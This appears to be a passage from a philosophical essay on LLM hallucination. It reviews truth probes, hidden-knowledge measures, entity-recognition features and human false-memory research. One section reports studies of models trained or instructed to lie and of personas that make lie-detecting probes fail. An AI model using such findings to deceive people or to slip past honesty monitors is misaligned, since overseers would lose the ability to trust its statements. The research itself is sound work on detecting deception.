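$$\bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would add 0.25 to the loss for each pair. Burns and colleagues reported that the probe was over 80% accurate on many datasets, slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Its accuracy was 62% on GPT-J, the only model they tested of the type behind today's chat assistants.

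Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 statements labeled true or false, covering cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false statements by swapping values in a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They reasoned that a model needs to register whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that people once believed this, while a text that says the Earth orbits the sun may go on to discuss other planets.

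They trained each probe on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama, accuracy by topic ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. A classifier of the same design using vectors from BERT, an earlier language model, scored only 54%.

The probe's output also differed from the probability that OPT assigned to the sentence's text. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people often write the first sentence. The probe gave the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.62. But it gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which is true, though oddly worded.

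The probe did worse on sentences that OPT had generated itself. Azaria and Mitchell checked 245 of them by hand and found just under half to be true. The probe labeled about 70% of them as true, and its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it was labeling anything plausible as true. Accuracy reached 71% after they used some of the sentences to set a stricter threshold.

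"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) explains how a model could register that a sentence is false and still generate it. One of its examples is "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger". The town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so once the model had produced "the republic of", it could no longer finish the sentence correctly. A probe that reads the model's activations at the last token detects the mistake only after the model has made it.

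Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the percentage accuracy of the probes trained with labels. For the columns marked "extra training", they also trained the probes on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other subject.

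| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, extra training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six results without extra training were worse than chance. A probe that ignored "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, since it would be wrong on every fact it had classified correctly without the "not". The figures of 37% to 41% suggest that "not" affected the probe, but far too little. Burns and colleagues' method also did poorly in this reconstruction, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, its probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones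 0.04, because it had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula.

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for directions in models' activations that separate true statements from false ones, then altered the activations along those directions. They reported that this could make a model treat a false statement as true, and vice versa, which is evidence that the model uses the information as well as containing it. But the direction for affirmative sentences about cities differed from the one for negated sentences about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various types of statement but have no single feature for truth.

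*Truth is Universal* (2024) also addressed the early probes' failure on negated statements. Its classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The failure on negation was therefore a fault of the early probes and did not prove that the activations lack a better signal of truth.

### Answers that a model encodes but does not give

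Researchers can test whether a model separates true from false using statements they write, but hallucination concerns the model's own output. Hadas Orgad and colleagues found early evidence in 2024 that a classifier trained on a model's internal states could pick out better answers than the model normally gives. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure this gap.

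They define knowledge by ranking. For a given question, take every pair of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. If $S$ is some way of scoring answers, the model's knowledge of the fact according to $S$ is

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

With two correct and three wrong answers there are six pairs, and a score that orders four of them correctly gives $K = 0.67$. This definition is useful because it can compare two kinds of score. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. If the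 internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

The test used about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who made a product, which record label a musician is on, or who wrote a book. These questions are hard to guess and have a single right answer. For each one, Gekhman and colleagues took the model's most probable answer and sampled 1,000 more, and a second language model marked them all. If the right answer was missing, the researchers added it.

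All three models scored higher on internal knowledge than on external knowledge, by an average of 40% in relative terms. At that average, an external $K$ of 0.5 would correspond to an internal $K$ of 0.7. The gap varied widely by model, from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% over taking the model's most probable answer. Accuracy would have improved by a further 40% if the model could have generated the answers that the probe ranked first.

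Some of the gap may come from what the probe learned about typical right answers, because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores involved no such training. The answers that Gekhman and colleagues added also came from a database, so the probe may have picked them out by their form. Still, if even part of the gap is real, some false answers come from a model whose activations favour the true one. Such a model is closer to Frankfurt's original bullshitter, who could respect the truth but doesn't, than to a system with no access to the truth.

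### Features for known and unknown names

Many fabrications start further back, with a question about something the model cannot recall at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for a signal of this in Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation vector down into a few items from a very large dictionary:

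$$x \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b.$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction that ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept, called a feature, and $a_j$ is how active that feature is. For any given token, most of the $a_j$ are zero. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of one $d_j$ to its activations.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and not the other across all four types of entity, and found the clearest ones in the middle layers. In the 2B model, one feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

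To test whether the model used these features, the researchers asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown entities. The unaltered model declined to answer some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, it declined nearly all. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, it declined slightly fewer than the unaltered model had. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the known-entity feature.

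The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own activations, and adding vectors that large shows what a direction can do more clearly than what it ordinarily does. Ferrando and colleagues therefore altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on that direction. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

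Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. In that model, the features seem to affect how facts are recalled. Certain parts of the network retrieve facts about a name by attending to its last token, and they attend to it less when the unknown-entity feature is active. Post-training apparently connected these existing features to declining questions. The features are less closely connected to the model's reports about itself. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted this only a little.

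A different feature, in an earlier 2B Gemma assistant, predicts errors on the questions the model does answer. Its activation just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature is active on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" or a test of a card game on platforms still to be announced. Unlike the signal in Azaria and Mitchell's probes, this one is present before the model produces a statement.

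### A refusal and a misfire

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how recognition and refusal interact in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with an approximate copy built from 30 million features, graphed which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt, and then tested the graph by altering the original model.

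Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to it. When they presented the text as a sentence to continue, outside the chat format, the model produced "Pickleball". In the chat format, it produced an apology, stating that it could find no definite record of such a sports figure. The graph for the apology shows two competing pathways. Features related to sport promote the name of a sport, while "can't answer" features oppose it. The chat format itself activates the "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default. The pieces of the name "Michael Batkin" activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further, and the model produces the apology.

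When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Artificially activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model fabricate an answer, as expected if this account is right. It named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to replies such as "Underspecified".

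When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it wrongly named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the Anthropic study, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

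On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they were inhibiting the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Activating the same features on the Batson prompt made it hallucinate, and stronger activation made it hallucinate more. The model had recognised the name and proceeded as if it had the answer. The same may well happen with the obscure but real papers and artworks that models get wrong more often than invented ones.

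Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. They needed large interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan. The circuit applies to names in a question, but Schwartz's first request to ChatGPT named no case, so there was no unfamiliar name that could have triggered this kind of refusal.

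A model's recognition of an entity does not indicate whether the fact it recalls is correct. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* applied similar interventions in other languages. It reports that in Arabic the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering works on this mistaken fact just as it does on correct ones.

### Where the signals fail

That result fits a broader objection that probes for truth may actually detect recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested this with facts from Wikidata, a public database. It separated wrong answers that have no connection to the subject from those that draw on something the model has learned about it. The internal states for the second kind resembled those for correct answers, because the model was recalling real associations in both cases.

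The Karpathy error is of this second kind, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is about it. An answer that he wrote *Silent Spring* would be less connected to his work and, on this account, easier to detect from the model's internal states. If so, probes are most likely to miss the errors that readers find hardest to notice.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* questions the assumption that every statement a probe classifies must be either true or false for the model. A probe with only two options must label a statement true or false even if it concerns something the model has never encountered, so the paper's method adds a third option, "neither". Across 16 open models, including base and chat versions, and three new datasets, the paper found that common probing methods did not yield a reliable direction that carried over to new material. In some settings they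 did worse than asking the model directly. The signals for truth and falsehood were also not symmetric, so a weak signal of truth did not amount to a signal of falsehood.

Role-play is a harder test because what a character would say can differ from what is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. They then ran eight published probes on these responses. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt.

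If the truths came from an ordinary assistant and the falsehoods from a conspiracy theorist, a probe could score well by detecting the conspiracy theorist. Using one persona for both leaves only truth to separate the answers. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that probes need training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts, as the cows and camels example also suggests.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney verified the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. The detectors were a judge that read the reasoning, a classifier based on token probabilities and two activation probes. He also tested them on 31 open models, with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, that were only instructed to lie. On those, all four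 detectors improved as the models became more capable. On the 13 trained models, every detector except the judge did much worse. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were readable in their reasoning.

Probes should detect lies more easily than hallucinations, because a model that lies has the truth available. If probes miss lies, a probe's failure to flag a fabrication is poor evidence that the model has no internal sign of the error. Likewise, a high truth score from a probe is poor evidence that the model believes what it stated.

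### Four conditions for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements, each a matter of degree, for an internal signal to count as something like a belief. The signal must be accurate on statements that the model should have got right given its training text. It must be coherent, so that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite readings, and a rewording of either gets the same reading as the original. It must be uniform, meaning that the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and people. Finally, the model must use the signal to produce its output.

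Several conditions are needed because each is easy to satisfy alone. The first truth probes were accurate but not coherent. Burns and colleagues trained their probe for coherence, and in the reconstruction it achieved this by detecting the word "not". The table applies the conditions to the main signals.

| Signal | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's probes | 71–83% on new topics | fails on negation | new topics, but not new sentence forms | not shown |
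| Later truth directions | up to 94% on simple statements | better on negation | many probes fail under personas | some, when models judge statements |
| Gekhman and colleagues' probe | better than output probabilities | not tested | four kinds of fact | weak, since the model often gives another answer |
| Known- and unknown-entity features | track recall, not truth | misspelling can flip them | four kinds of entity | strong for refusals |
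| Gemma's uncertainty feature | AUROC of 0.73 | not tested | three kinds of entity | not shown |

Researchers have tested coherence the least thoroughly. Checking negations is only a start, because a belief should also respond to evidence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) therefore tests probes on statements that follow affirmed or denied premises. A probe for belief should rate "Anna is in France" higher after "Anna is in Paris" than after "Anna is not in Paris." *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asked models related questions about the same fact and found that larger models passed its consistency checks more often. But this is evidence about their answers, and an internal signal could still be incoherent.

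The use column shows stronger evidence that models use recognition signals than that they use the signals found by the probes that come closest to truth, which is awkward for inflationists. Gekhman and colleagues' result even depends on limited use, because they count knowledge as hidden only if the model's output probabilities fail to reflect it.

A model can, however, use facts without marking them as true. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Texas were active as it produced the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model was evidently combining the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, which doesn't require a separate judgement that either is true. Herrmann and Levinstein's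 conditions don't cover this kind of use, because they require a signal that marks sentences as true or false.

### What remains of the indifference claim

Taken literally, the indifference claim is false of the models in these experiments. Before Gemma answers a question, one of its features imperfectly separates the questions it will answer correctly from those it will get wrong. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the text it predicts. He inferred this from the training objective, which is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce.

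A deflationist can make the narrower claim that the signals track how well a model recalls something, and that recall goes together with truth only because most of the training text is accurate. The evidence for this claim is fairly good, since it explains why a misspelt name counts as unknown, why Karpathy's familiar name produced a wrong answer and why errors built on real associations look like correct recall. It also predicts that a signal of recall should be as strong for a misconception that is common in the training text as for a true fact, while a signal of truth should be weaker for the misconception. OPT's probe rated "The Earth is flat" as false despite the sentence's high probability, which counts slightly against the narrower claim, but statements that the Earth isn't flat are also very common in text.

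The narrower claim is also much less specific to machines. People judge whether they know something partly by how familiar it feels and how easily an answer comes to mind, and someone who sincerely believes a misconception has no inner sign that it is false. If she differs from the model at all, it is because she can then check the belief against other things she knows or look for evidence. The experiments on Haiku and Gemma measured single answers, given without searching or step-by-step reasoning, so they don't show how far current systems can do the same.

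## Whether fabrication counts against understanding

People also misjudge what they know, and nobody infers from this that they cannot understand language. Whether the same inference is any better for models depends on its premises. Grzankowski and colleagues call its general form the robustness strategy. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor starts to suspect that she has been cheating, or that he has reused questions and she has memorised the answers. For a model $M$ and a capacity $C$, the reasoning runs:

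1. If $M$ has $C$, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which $C$ is enough.
2. $M$ fails at some task of this type.
3. We should therefore lower our credence (our degree of belief) that $M$ has $C$, because $C$ is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The conclusion is modest, since a credence may fall and still be high. To apply the argument to fabrication, a deflationist also has to say which capacity is in question. It could be grasping what a sentence says, knowing whether it is true, or knowing whether one knows.

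### Which ability a fabrication tests

A model that grasps sentences should be able to paraphrase them, draw consequences from them and notice contradictions. Naming a court case about an airline's bankruptcy also takes knowledge of the case. The second premise requires a failure at a task for which grasping sentences is enough, so it doesn't hold if fabrication is the only evidence.

Failures to keep track of a text are more relevant than fabrication to whether models understand. The Varghese ruling starts with one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about a lost seat. That incoherence is better evidence of a poor grasp of the text than the fact that the case does not exist. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son, because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon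 is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle is changed so that the mother died, which contradicts the text they were given without inventing any fact about the world.

Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a failure in 2023 that is harder to classify. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. If GPT-4 failed to infer "B is A" from "A is B", that counts against its having understood "A is B". But Cappelen and Dever suggest in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that people may have the same difficulty, since someone interested in Cruise may keep no mental file on Pfeiffer. Berglund and colleagues also found that models could reverse such a sentence when it was in the prompt, which suggests a problem with recall.

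Fabrication is more relevant to the second ability, knowing whether a sentence is true. ChatGPT's assurance that Varghese was real is strong evidence that it did not know the case was invented, unless something prevented it from using that knowledge. But people and models can know some facts and not others. Ignorance about one court case is little evidence of ignorance about the capital of France, and no person can recognise the truth on every subject.

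For the third ability, the first premise needs an extra condition, because a model with some sign of its own ignorance may still guess if its training rewarded guessing. Even so, persistent fabrication calls this ability into question more directly than the others, because a model can abstain without knowing the missing fact.

Some deflationists mean a different kind of understanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial functional understanding in limited domains, such as generalising systematically and reasoning in several steps. It denies that they have the experiential understanding that people have, partly because they lack bodies and do not keep learning. Fabrication is poor evidence about whether a system has experiential understanding, since people make things up despite having it and a database can be accurate without it.

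### Lapses and missing abilities

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its use on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is confused by the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands that other people can have false beliefs. Similarly, a base model may fail to answer in the required format even though it gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons between models and people can also be unfair, because human participants often get instructions and practice trials that models do not.

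Grzankowski and colleagues give three reasons why a model might perform below its competence: the task makes extra demands, the model has too little computation, or other mechanisms inside it interfere. DeepSeek-V3's trouble with counting letters is probably an example of the first.

One way to recognise a lapse is to remove the suspected obstacle. Cappelen and Dever gave ChatGPT the old puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, but made the boat big enough for everything. ChatGPT gave the usual solution with several crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not assume it had seen the puzzle before, it put everything in the boat at once. It could evidently use the information about the boat, although it had not done so the first time.

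The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran is a similar test for fabrication. Since it cut errors, the models must have had some information about their uncertainty that they didn't use when answering normally. Using a probe, Gekhman and colleagues found a rarer lapse, in which a model's activations favoured a correct answer that it never produced in a thousand attempts. But a model that never learned a fact has no hidden competence to recall it, so its only possible lapse is failing to abstain.

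How much an error counts against understanding also depends on where it occurs. Cappelen and Dever point out that someone who adds 3477 and 2508 and gets 5975 is off by only ten and can probably add, whereas someone who thinks 1 and 1 make 3 may not be able to. Inventing a detail about an obscure paper is more like the first mistake, while inventing a capital of France would be more like the second.

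The distinction between competence and performance can be abused, because someone determined to credit models with understanding could call every failure a lapse. To make that excuse credible, they should be able to predict when the failure will go away. Cappelen and Dever compare judging a model to judging a safecracker who fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, his employers have learned the limits of a useful ability. If they can find no pattern in his failures, they may have to conclude that he can only go through the motions of safecracking.

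### The reply that people do it too

Cappelen and Dever defend a much stronger inflationism than Grzankowski and colleagues. They hold that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans as well as understanding, so hallucination is a serious challenge for them. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, adapting a question that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had put to GPT-3. ChatGPT replied that Dave Yeates had walked from Shakespeare Beach, near Dover, to Calais at low tide in 1975, in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. When they asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it correctly replied that no one could. Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers to such questions "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, the model had no idea that it had no idea.

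Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that hallucinating models lack the degree of consistency and responsiveness to reality that beliefs and understanding require. They first reply that giving a wrong answer is still answering. They then point out that eight-year-olds contradict themselves, get facts wrong and make things up, and that nobody takes this as evidence that the children do not understand language. Any standard of performance required for understanding must therefore be one that a child can meet.

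They also consider three ways of improving the objection. A critic might argue that models make more mistakes than a child. But one can make a child's success rate as high or as low as one likes by choosing the tasks. The same is true of models, whose hallucination rates differ greatly between LongFact and HalluHard.

A critic could instead argue that models' mistakes are too extreme. Someone who says that the capital of Missouri is St. Louis, not Jefferson City, has made an ordinary mistake, but someone who answers "the Andromeda galaxy" probably hasn't understood the question. Cappelen and Dever reply that a bizarre answer is less damaging if there is a good explanation for it. The question about the Channel presupposes that somebody has walked across, so no direct answer can be right. They suggest that if ChatGPT has a powerful compulsion to do as users ask, it might produce nonsense rather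 than reject the question.

People can miss false presuppositions too. Grzankowski and colleagues describe the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller models often did the same. But this is a much smaller mistake than naming a man who walked to France, and people who make it don't usually invent further details.

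The third version of the objection is that models fail at easy tasks, where nothing excuses a failure. Cappelen and Dever answer that what is easy for people may not be easy for models. Human vision evolved in a world of mostly convex objects, so people see the inside of a hollow mask as a face bulging outwards. Nobody concludes from this illusion that people can't see. Training may similarly determine which conditions are normal for a model.

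Cappelen and Dever's proposal that ChatGPT was compelled to answer the question about the Channel is testable. If they are right, ChatGPT should reject the question more often when the prompt explicitly allows it to. Its next answer gives them some support, since it evidently had the relevant information about the Channel's width and depth. But a deflationist can reply that each question elicited the kind of text that usually follows it, and that no process compared the two answers. The contradiction between the answers is therefore a bigger problem for inflationists than the fictional record.

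The comparison with children shows only that making things up is compatible with understanding, and making things up could still be evidence against it. A child gives so much other evidence that she understands, for instance by fetching what someone asks for, that her inventions can hardly lower anyone's confidence that she does. For models, the two sides disagree about how strong the other evidence is.

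Grzankowski and colleagues accept that even permissive inflationists should treat "a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors" as strong evidence against a capacity. They don't say how bad the pattern would have to be. They note that models make some mistakes that people would not make, but match or outperform people on other tasks. How much those mistakes matter depends on which features of human performance are essential to the capacity and which merely accompany it in people.

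If the capacity is grasping a question, the catastrophic pattern would be models often giving the wrong kind of answer to ordinary questions, like "the Andromeda galaxy". Most fabrications are the right kind of answer but false, like "St. Louis". When a lawyer asks for a court decision, the model invents one, with judges and a docket number. This suggests that it registered what the lawyer wanted, although a deflationist will say that it registered only the form.

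### False memory, overclaiming and confabulation

Psychologists can give healthy people false memories by reading them a list of words. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, adapted a method that James Deese published in 1959. They read 36 students six lists of 12 words, each made up of words associated with one that was not on the list. For example, one list included "table", "sit", "legs" and "sofa", but not "chair". After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. The students wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled a word from the middle of a list. They added some other wrong word for only 14% of the lists.

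In a recognition test afterwards, the students thought that 84% of the missing words had been on the lists, and they were sure about 58%. For words that had been on the lists, the figures were 86% and 75%. False recall rose to 55% in a second experiment, with 30 students and lists of 15 words. When students falsely recognised the missing word from a list they had already tried to recall, they said 72% of the time that they remembered hearing it.

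These errors followed associations between words. Deese had found a correlation of 0.87 between how often people falsely recalled a list's missing word and how often the listed words brought it to mind in a separate test. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found that they differ greatly in how often they produce false memories.

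Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel between some human errors and hallucinations in which a model presents plausible, associated information as fact. They argue that such errors may be evidence of something like associative reasoning in both people and models, but do not show that either lacks other kinds of reasoning.

However, models do not always make the same mistake as people on the same task. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave models 12 lists in the first message, then asked about individual words in 168 further messages. It reports that the larger models were not susceptible to the human error. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it appears, because the lists remained in the models' context, and a person who could look back at the lists would also do well. Most fabrications, by contrast, concern what a model retained from training.

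Models may be prone to recombining things they have learned. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) tested them for the fan effect, in which the more facts people learn about something, the harder they find it to recognise any one of them. The models recognised nearly all the items they had studied, but they accepted more false recombinations of those items as the number of associations rose. This resembles the blending that Pinker described.

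People also claim to know things that do not exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning investigated it in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge*, they asked about 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of particular terms. Some terms were real, such as "home equity", but the researchers had invented others, such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of their actual knowledge.

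In another experiment, the researchers warned 49 participants that some terms would be fake. According to Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, those who considered themselves experts were still more likely to claim familiarity with made-up terms such as "meta-toxins". When the researchers boosted some people's confidence in their knowledge of North American geography, those people became more likely to claim familiarity with nonexistent places such as Lake Othello, Wisconsin.

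*Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do*, from INFORMS, describes experiments in which one short lesson on GPS technology made people more likely than a control group to claim knowledge of made-up GPS terms. Models similarly make errors on real but obscure subjects that they have only partial information about. Still, a model that invents a definition of a made-up term like "annualized credit" and cites a source for it goes further than a person who ticks a box to claim familiarity with the term.

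People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a severe lack of vitamin B1, may confabulate, giving a detailed but entirely untrue account of what they did yesterday and sincerely believing it. Many can still follow a conversation, and their false answers fit the questions. Doctors can check their comprehension separately, for instance by asking them to carry out an instruction. Damage to comprehension usually looks different. People with Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may speak fluently but use wrong or made-up words and struggle to follow simple instructions.

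These patients are the best human evidence that a speaker can fabricate in detail and still understand speech. But they learned language long before their memories failed, so doctors have good reason to expect their understanding survived. A model has no earlier healthy period to support the same expectation. Cappelen and Dever also grant that in severe dementia or schizophrenia, the capacity for thought may at times break down so badly that the person arguably has no beliefs.

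### Differences between human and model errors

Marcus argues that the resemblance between human and model errors is superficial. People say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders, while a model's errors come from statistically reconstructing likely words. He offers no measurements to support the contrast. He is probably right that the mechanisms differ, but this does not settle whether models understand. Any system unlike a human brain will make mistakes differently, and it may also get things right differently.

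His further point, that true and false outputs come from the same process, also applies to people to some extent. In Roediger and McDermott's experiments, the words people falsely remembered probably came from ordinary associations between words. Marcus adds that human error doesn't fix a machine's limitations. That is a good reason not to be complacent about reliability, but it is not a reason to think that models fail to understand.

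A more serious difference between human false memories and models' fabrications is the amount of detail. The students in Roediger and McDermott's experiment added a single word that fitted an obvious theme, while ChatGPT supplied a name, a year, a route and a time for a walk that nobody could have taken. Healthy people rarely do this unless they are joking or lying, because someone who makes up a time of 5 hours and 2 minutes usually notices that she is making it up. The detail is therefore evidence against a model's ability to tell whether it knows something, but much weaker evidence against its grasp of what a record is.

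Fabrication rates in people and models are hard to compare because researchers rarely ask both the same open-ended questions. On HalluHard, even recent models made unsupported claims more than half the time without search. A person without access to a library would probably refuse to write a detailed literature review with citations, while many models will try. The students in the memory experiments made few errors besides the one the lists induced, which suggests that they could follow the instruction not to guess. Moon's small models barely changed how often they answered when the prompt required more confidence.

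Lack of hesitation distinguishes models from people less clearly. The students were sure of more than half the missing words, so sincere people can be confident about things that never happened. But the students tended to write the missing word late, on average seventh of about nine, and they were less often sure of missing words than of real ones. A model's invented sentence may read as smoothly as a true one, even if the model assigned low probabilities to its tokens.

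### How far persistence should lower a credence

The robustness strategy requires a lower credence but does not specify how much lower. Bayes' theorem does. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that a model grasps what its sentences say, $D$ the hypothesis that it does not, and $E$ the observation that models still fabricate in October 2026. Then

$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid D)}.$$

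The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. The probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 50% in $U$. She thinks persistent fabrication was 99% likely if models do not understand and 95% likely if they do, since understanding does not supply missing facts and the lower bounds on error apply either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and her credence falls from 50% to 49%.

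The next table keeps the 99% fixed and varies the other two judgments. Each entry is the credence in $U$ after taking persistent fabrication into account.

| Chance of persistence if models understand | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 49% | 79% |
| 50% | 11% | 34% | 67% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

Persistence makes almost no difference in the top row, whatever the starting credence, but it is strong evidence against understanding in the bottom row. To justify a figure as low as 10%, a deflationist has to explain why a system that understood its sentences would very probably have stopped inventing things by now, when people who understand their own sentences still invent things.

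The probability of persistence given $D$ matters less, provided it is high. If someone put it at only 90%, perhaps because developers might have found a way to filter out errors, her credence in $U$ would rise from 50% to 51%.

The same observation is stronger evidence about the third ability. A model that knew when it did not know would probably fabricate less, so one might put the chance that fabrication persists at 40% if models have this ability and 99% if they do not. Credence that they have it would then fall from 50% to 29%. Someone who thinks that training rewards guessing even in a model that knows its limits might use 80% instead of 40%, and her credence would fall only to 45%.

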